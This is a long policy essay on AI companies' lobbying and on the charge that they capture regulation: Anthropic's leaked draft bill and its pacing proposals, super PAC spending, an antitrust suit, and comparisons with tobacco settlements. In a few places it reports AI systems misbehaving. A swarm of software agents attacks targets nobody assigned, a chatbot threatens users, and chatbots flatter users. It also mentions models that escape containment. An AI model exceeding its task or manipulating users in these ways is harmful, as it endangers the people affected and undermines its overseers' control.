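- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The Commerce Department could not block a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators.
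- The court would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.
- California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law would lose their force, and the Commerce Department could never set stricter standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt those state laws, so the objection to preemption is strongest when taken together with the draft's weak federal powers. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

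Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June ideas as legislative text, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino also conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough", and that the company promised to revise it. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

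Court review is a reasonable safeguard against the arbitrary decisions Amodei warned about in June, but that is no reason for the court to consider only the costs of acting. On that point, the draft protected developers more than his essay led readers to expect.

### The September call and the November plan

Before the leak, Amodei had gone further in public. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had recently launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack.

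He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal, but the other two depended on other companies or governments.

Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call within hours, according to *AI*, a newsletter article on Amodei's plans (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use for training, disagreed. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

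The four executives had backed a direction. They had not agreed to a text, since Amodei had not yet written one. He published an outline of a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. As Parekh describes the outline, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would have five parts:

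1. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
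5. Models that crossed certain capability thresholds could not go ahead unless their safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei now also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, which reversed the position in the leaked draft six weeks earlier. The power to block training inside a company went beyond his June proposal, which concerned deployment.

Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the fourth rule for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety research may continue. It also delayed training its next model from November until at least January, moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. Amodei called these steps experiments.

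Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short for a danger that Amodei describes as grave. The wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei would impose by law. The gap does not prove bad faith, because a company has a reason to accept less when acting alone than it would accept along with its competitors. The six-week training delay is probably the larger sacrifice, because Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

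### Political spending

Companies, executives and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on a race but not give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes a strategy of blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who propose them.

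Public First, its rival, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The condition limits the gift's direct use, but a nonprofit can still spend such money on other costs and on advocacy on legislation.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, more than two fifths of it on one race. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th district. Stan puts the spending at more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, a slightly higher total than Sledge's $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim Bores's defeat as a warning to other candidates, but the winner also favoured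 regulation.

In the general election Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and most Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then OpenAI had published a plan for federal regulation, but donations from its president, Brockman, had helped pay for attacks on the legislator who wrote a state law that the company had welcomed. Although the donations were personal, they gave lawmakers reason to doubt how firmly OpenAI's leaders supported state regulation.

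### The charge of capture

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture through "massive corporate lobbying". Two years later David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

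According to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, Sacks argued after the September essay that if the companies think they are moving too fast, they can slow down without the government's permission. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, which set off the new alarm. The first argument is the stronger one. Amodei answered that a company slowing down alone would fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic's delays in November partly addressed Sacks's argument by showing that the company would give up some time without a law requiring it.

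The columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is too weak a word. He argues that an industry captures a regulator that someone else created, but the AI companies created the regulation themselves. The leaked draft, which appeared a month later, was a good example.

Advocates of open models, which anyone can download and alter, object more specifically to rules that assume developers control their models after release. Such rules would place little burden on Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access through their own servers and can monitor users, withdraw a model or install a new safeguard. Developers can do none of this once people have downloaded a model, so the rules could end open releases at the frontier. Opponents of SB 1047 made this case in 2024, and legislators responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer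 controlled. The objection is stronger against Amodei's later plans, because blocking or recalling a model works only before people have copied it.

Some of the developers' own words support the charge. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine but still did not want him to decide the pace. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design.

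The companies answer that the rules they support exempt small firms. When Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because many were Anthropic's customers. According to an analysis in Lawfare, he has repeatedly argued that companies not at the frontier should face fewer hurdles.

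This is a good answer for start-ups that build products on other companies' models. It is less complete for a company that wants to compete with Anthropic, because it must cross the computing threshold. But training a model of that size already costs so much that the price of an audit would rarely deter anyone. A government power to block training is a bigger risk for a newcomer, whose investors might not wait through a long dispute.

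The proposed 60 to 90 day wait could help companies that are behind. The leader could not use its best model for research during the wait, while a rival with a weaker model could carry on until it reached the frontier. The rule would be an odd choice for Amodei if he wanted only to protect Anthropic's lead.

### The subscribers' lawsuit and the antitrust waiver

On 18 September 2026, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini or SpaceXAI's Grok sued the four companies in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that a subscription is worth less when progress is slower than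 it would be under competition. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but not from holding the same opinion, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made commitments to each other. Posts on a single day are weak evidence of that. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, so their case is not an objection to a law that imposes the same slowdown.

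Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. The companies did not immediately comment on the suit.

Critics saw the waiver as the clearest sign of self-interest. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a demand that the companies stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so that they can "form a cartel". But the idea predated the September essay and had support outside the companies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust suits may deter joint safety tests and information sharing even when these would clearly help the public.

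A proposal in Lawfare offers an alternative to a waiver. The Justice Department and the FTC would state that they will judge honest safety research by the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Courts condemn some other agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking about their effects. The statement would protect a joint test for dangerous capabilities without giving the companies permission to agree on release dates.

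An agreement to pause is much harder to fit under such guidance, and another article in Lawfare treats it as the most severe form of the problem. Companies would be withholding better products, which would both improve safety and harm customers. If the public wants a slowdown, a law would at least let elected officials decide how long it lasts and would bind companies that had not joined the agreement.

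### Research on capture

Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. The method they described most often was influencing which problems officials discuss, which came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine.

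The interviews recorded experts' fears before most of these bills existed, so they cannot show whether capture has happened. Sacks expects rules heavy enough to crush small competitors, but the experts mainly feared that rules would be too light to restrain the large companies. The criticism of Anthropic's leaked draft, and much of the criticism of Leading the Future, was also about rules being too light.

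*Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, a later work by the AI Now Institute, supports the experts' point about agenda-setting. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that officials' interest in extreme risks from AI strengthened the government's ties with the industry, and that most of the resulting safety efforts were voluntary and led by companies. That was a fair description of 2023, when the developers' main commitments were promises to the White House. It fits SB 53 less well, because a company can now be fined up to $1 million for breaking its published safety framework.

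## How far the tobacco comparison holds for AI

Researchers compared technology companies with tobacco companies before any of the current AI bills existed. Most of this work is about how the two industries influence research and public debate. Little of it deals with whether to support a law that a company also wants, the question that split the health groups.

### Published comparisons

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry effort to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58 percent) had received grants or awards from large technology companies.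 But the paper's tables show the same rate for professors working on AI of any kind (48 of 83), so the figures don't show that companies singled out ethics researchers.

The two authors do not claim that technology companies meant to influence academics, and they note that the tobacco companies' intentions are known only because lawsuits made their documents public. They also admit to choosing tobacco partly for its effect on readers, because colleagues who had dismissed conflicts of interest took them more seriously after a "negative gut reaction". The comparison therefore needs care, since disgust at cigarette companies can persuade people before they have checked whether the two cases are alike.

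*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that industries facing regulation tend to seek delay by calling for more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 complained of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". The wording is similar, but by 1965 large studies had already linked smoking to early death, and nobody had comparable evidence of AI catastrophes in 2024. The paper's better example is an article calling for evidence-based AI policy that did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors.

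*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that industry manipulation of research on information technology is "already well underway". It notes that technology companies' own researchers have far more money than academic labs and no duty to publish. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* also cites the tobacco industry's history of funding research as a warning about AI companies' incentives.

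Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 tactics companies use to influence regulation, drawing partly on research about tobacco, oil and drug companies. They then found 249 examples in 100 news articles. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, AI companies use "similar techniques to Big Tobacco". The method could hardly have produced a different answer, because the list came partly from research on tobacco. The list was also hard to apply. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences, they had recorded exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, they had no tactics in common.

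The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril rejects the usual form of the comparison in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He describes how cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the findings on smoking directly. He argues that AI executives do the reverse and talk constantly about how dangerous their products could become. He still regards this as a strategy that draws attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms.

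### A deal over children and chatbots

In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reached an agreement in California that resembles the tobacco talks more closely than any frontier AI bill does. The year before, Common Sense had co-sponsored a bill on chatbots and children. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill and Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense then filed a ballot measure, and OpenAI responded with a competing one that, CalMatters (2026) reports, largely repeated existing law.

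OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their measures on 9 January. Common Sense Media (2026) called itself the author of the new text. The merged measure would have made companies check users' ages and barred them from aiming advertisements at children or sharing children's data without a parent's consent, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). It left out a clause from Common Sense's original that would have let families sue when chatbots caused harm, according to an article on MEXC.

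Other advocates objected to how the deal was negotiated and to its terms. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that Common Sense had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had lobbied alongside Common Sense, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. His group and Tech Oversight California told legislators that the measure covered only "severe harms" and would therefore protect companies from claims over emotional distress. Bennett also warned that if voters approved the measure, changing it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Common Sense did not answer these points directly but said the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country.

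Matthew Myers's colleagues had made nearly the same complaints in 1997 about secret talks, legal protection for the companies and terms that would be hard to undo. The California dispute ended much sooner. Legislators wrote their own bill, SB 1119. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in August that it "strongly supports" the bill, and he signed it on 10 September. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act can be held liable.

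The advocates who refused the January deal got a law eight months later that left companies open to liability, while the health groups waited eleven years between the McCain bill and the 2009 Act. But the California groups had an easier task because their legislature could act without any company's consent, whereas several of the 1997 advertising limits depended on the companies waiving constitutional rights. The January deal may also have helped, since OpenAI could not easily oppose the kind of rules in August that it had publicly supported that winter.

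### The terms side by side

The frontier AI proposals have some features of the 1997 settlement and some of the 2009 Act.

| | Global settlement, 1997 | 2009 Act | AI rules that developers backed or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did rivals oppose it? | No, the four largest companies negotiated it | Yes, including Reynolds and Lorillard | Developers split over SB 1047; several backed the September 2026 call to slow down |
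| Small firms | Escrow payments for companies that stayed out | Fees in proportion to sales, but costly clearance for new products | Lighter duties below $500 million in revenue; Amodei's later plans are harder on open models |
| Liability protection | Yes | No new protection | None in SB 53; critics said the OpenAI and Common Sense measure included some |
| Preemption | Partial | State product standards and pack warnings | In Anthropic's leaked draft, but not in Amodei's November outline |
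| Antitrust exemption | Yes, for joint action on youth smoking | No | Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks |
| Did advocates help with the text? | Myers advised the attorneys general | The Campaign negotiated with Philip Morris | Encode worked on SB 53; Common Sense wrote the merged ballot measure |

Philip Morris's rivals opposed the 2009 Act, an ambiguous sign that it might help the market leader. AI companies' positions depend more on what they sell. In late July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and methods that help China build powerful open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A day later Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that wide access to AI was itself a safeguard against control by a few companies. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with cheap open ones, so it could gain from the controls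 it proposed. Those controls are the clearest case of raising rivals' costs among the AI proposals, and they affect foreign and open-model developers more than OpenAI or Google.

The exemption for small firms is a more important difference. The 2009 Act required small cigarette makers to get the same clearance for a new brand as Philip Morris, whereas SB 53 places its heavier duties on large developers, the companies most likely to be accused of writing the law for their own benefit. The charge that company-backed rules entrench the leading firms is therefore weaker for the AI laws already in force than it was for tobacco, where the clearance system probably did keep new cigarettes off the market. The charge would be stronger for an AI law that let the government block training.

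What Myers did resembles the work of Common Sense, which negotiated the text of its proposal with the company it wanted to regulate, but not that of Encode, a small nonprofit that worked on a bill OpenAI did not endorse.

### Benefits and harms

Cigarettes kill people who use them as the maker intends, and they offer no benefit of comparable size. Health groups could welcome almost any fall in sales, so they could judge a law by how many fewer people smoked. There is no such simple measure for AI laws. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harm an algorithm does is much harder to show than a smoker's death. A rule that delays a dangerous model may also delay a useful medicine, so an AI safety group that works with a developer is not necessarily helping to sell a product that does more harm than good.

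This difference also makes it harder to copy tobacco control's firm practice of keeping the industry out of health policy altogether. The international tobacco treaty calls for governments to protect their health policies from tobacco companies' interests. Officials who refused to listen to AI developers would lose much of the technical knowledge they need, because outsiders often cannot study AI systems without the companies' permission.

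Even a useful product can be subject to a bad law, and a product's benefits do not determine whether the company that makes it should write its own rules. Drugs are useful, but regulators do not let drugmakers decide when a drug is safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses tobacco and nonprescription drugs together, and concludes that carefully targeted regulation can benefit both producers and consumers.

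The size of the risk could also outweigh the benefits. Smoking killed about 440,000 Americans a year. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an AI disaster that killed 440 million people would have the same expected toll, and most of the victims would not have chosen the risk. Nobody can measure that chance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and his colleagues quote, think estimating such probabilities is "not meaningful" because there are no past cases to learn from. The Cancer Society could at least argue from estimates of lives saved. AI safety groups that disagree about a bill often disagree about the danger itself, and they cannot settle the matter with a similar estimate.

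### Hidden and advertised risks

In 1954 the cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to put people's health above every other part of their business, although they had privately accepted the research linking smoking to cancer. Amodei and Altman, by contrast, have warned the public that their own industry's products could cause catastrophes.

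Kayser-Bril explains these warnings by saying that they made present harms look small and persuaded politicians that only the developers could control the technology. As evidence, he notes that executives, including Musk, called for a pause in March 2023 but did not pause, and that European leaders soon praised voluntary rules and later weakened the AI Act. He offers no document showing that the executives planned this, and thinks they more likely saw that the story was working and went along with it.

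His account fits 2023 better than 2026. In November, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block his company's training runs, and a company that wanted only to avoid regulation would have little reason to propose that. OpenAI also ended up supporting a law about a present harm, the danger chatbots pose to children. Still, Congress may never pass Amodei's proposals, and they burden Anthropic much less as proposals than they would as law.

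A better objection is that a company can advertise one risk while playing down another. The Capitol Forum's *It’s Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* compares chatbot makers with tobacco executives, arguing that OpenAI knew before releasing ChatGPT widely that its models tended to flatter and agree with users. Casper and his colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Guest (2026) goes further in *We've been here before!*, arguing that there is much to suggest AI companies are knowingly misleading the public.

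OpenAI has also sometimes defended itself in court as cigarette companies did. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, the company's lawyers argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused his death. Cigarette makers similarly argued that smokers had accepted the risk. But any company sued for damages may blame the user, and this defence does not show that OpenAI hid what it knew.

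Developers' openness about extreme risks sets them apart from tobacco companies, but it covers only some of AI's harms. It gives advocates little reason to trust the companies about flattery, addiction or self-harm, where warnings could put off customers much sooner than warnings about extreme risks.

### What lawsuits have revealed

In 1997 the threat of lawsuits led the tobacco companies to negotiate, and by the time the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids negotiated with Philip Morris in 2003, advocates could read what the company had said about them in private. AI safety groups have neither advantage to the same degree. They must judge Anthropic's or OpenAI's motives mostly from public statements, leaks and the bills that the companies circulate.

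But legal pressure is growing. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has sued OpenAI, that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled claims, and that courts have refused to give chatbots the protection that federal law gives websites from liability for what users post. By March, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides or psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group. These cases concern harm to individual users, so even if they produce documents as damaging as the tobacco industry's, those documents may reveal little about the risks that frontier AI bills address.

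Regulation could also uncover some of this information before anyone is hurt. Casper and his colleagues want the first AI rules to help governments identify and study risks, instead of waiting for proof of harm. SB 53 does part of this by requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. The California report draws a similar lesson from tobacco, but adds that transparency alone is not enough, because cigarette companies distorted public understanding even when the evidence was available. For advocates, this strengthens the case for accepting a modest disclosure law, provided it doesn't take away the right to sue.

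Employees of AI companies are another source that tobacco control mostly lacked. Axios reported that more than 1,200 people at frontier developers signed a July 2026 petition asking Washington to help create international tools for slowing AI development. Cigarette company employees who helped the industry's critics generally did so as whistleblowers. But signing a petition is different from releasing internal documents, and outsiders learn little from it about what executives are planning.

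### How advocates divide over company-backed rules

Common Sense Media is the clearest example of a group that works with a developer. Its founder, Jim Steyer, said he would use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted for children, according to LAist. His position is close to Myers's view that advocates should judge a bill by what it achieves, whoever else supports it.

EPIC and its allies campaign for AI laws, and EPIC has published its own model chatbot bill, but they object to letting companies write the laws. In a March 2026 letter, they urged OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure completely and wrote, "A company with this record does not get to write the rules." Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argues more broadly that letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed is a more immediate danger. Demand Progress,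 a campaign group, organised a coalition against federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI, and accused people behind OpenAI, Meta and Palantir of spending millions to remove safeguards.

Encode is harder to place because it treats OpenAI as an opponent on some bills and the company's employees as possible allies. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, has accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate critics, but in the same thread, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reprints, he said OpenAI's safety research deserved "genuine praise". Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, was encouraged by political donations from OpenAI employees who disagreed with their leaders. She told Inc. (2026) that the donations suggested staff felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose" what those leaders did.

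Anthropic helps to fund the Public First network, so these groups do not divide neatly by funding. The argument over the California measure was mainly about who had written it and whether families could sue.

Advocates who want AI development to stop or slow sharply have a deeper reason to distrust company support. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that restraint must be global and that countries must be able to verify it. It predicts that companies will lobby against such restraint, because they choose leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it. On that view, a developer's support for safety tests is little reason to expect it to support a halt.

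In September 2026, a month after this prediction appeared, the heads of several leading companies endorsed a slowdown, which partly contradicts it. But Amodei still opposes a halt, and Anthropic's 14-day wait falls far short of the lasting, international restraint that *The Closing Window* describes.

Some people in AI safety also worry that cooperation has already helped the companies. In an older discussion under a forum post by Akash, one commenter suggested that the AI safety community had created the race to build advanced AI. Another wanted effective altruists, whose movement is closely involved in AI safety, to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat the companies as the source of the danger. A third compared the companies with an oil giant. These are individual comments, not any organisation's policy, but the objection they raise would remain even if a company-backed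 bill were strong.

The tobacco groups disagreed about tactics, but they all wanted fewer people to smoke. AI safety groups do not share a single goal. Common Sense wants children to be able to use chatbots safely. An advocate of halting AI development, however, may see a law that makes AI seem trustworthy as a setback, because it could attract customers and investors. Michael Siegel and Alan Blum had a similar fear about FDA approval of cigarettes. They were a small minority in 2007, but people with the equivalent view about AI are harder to dismiss, because some leading developers now say that progress is too fast.

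### Whether companies have tried to divide their critics

There is public evidence that OpenAI has pressured its critics and that advocates have sometimes worked with it without knowing, but none that OpenAI or any other AI developer has planned to split the safety movement, as Philip Morris planned to split the tobacco control movement with Project Sunrise.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, the Midas Project and several other small nonprofits that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. According to Fortune (2025), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project wrote that OpenAI wanted, in effect, a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk, whom Encode had supported in court. According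 to The Decoder, he also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how it fitted with other standards. In another Decoder report, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to expose who was funding its critics.

Kwon's explanation is plausible for Encode, which had taken a side in the case. It is less convincing for requests as broad as the one Johnston described, since a question about Musk's money would not require a list of journalists. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which did not receive a subpoena, said the aim was to silence and intimidate critics, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. That is a serious charge, but it differs from accusing OpenAI of trying to turn critics against each other.

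The child-safety campaign comes closer to a divide-and-rule tactic in its effects. Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* says that early emails inviting child-safety groups to join did not mention OpenAI's involvement. One nonprofit leader who found out later described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarised a San Francisco Standard investigation. OpenAI had not hidden its role entirely. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with the state that January, listed the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". Still, groups should not have needed to search state records to learn this before deciding whether to join.

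The deal did separate Common Sense from its former partners. But the critics LAist interviewed suggested other motives for OpenAI, such as fear of a stricter ban for teenagers or a wish to make the rules hard to change. A company that wants a compromise will usually approach the group most likely to accept one, which can divide a movement even if the company doesn't intend to.

*The Closing Window* also cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that focused on discrediting critics. This resembles one part of Project Sunrise, but no evidence has emerged that the site was meant to set moderates against other critics. According to Obsolete, OpenAI denies giving any money or other support to Leading the Future, the super PAC to which its president contributed.

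Money could also divide AI safety groups without any company planning it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company. A group that hopes for a grant may soften its criticism without being asked, as Abdalla and Abdalla argue happens with academics. AI has no archive like the one that revealed Philip Morris's plan, so the lack of such a document from an AI company is weak evidence that no plan exists, and the tobacco papers cannot show whether one does.
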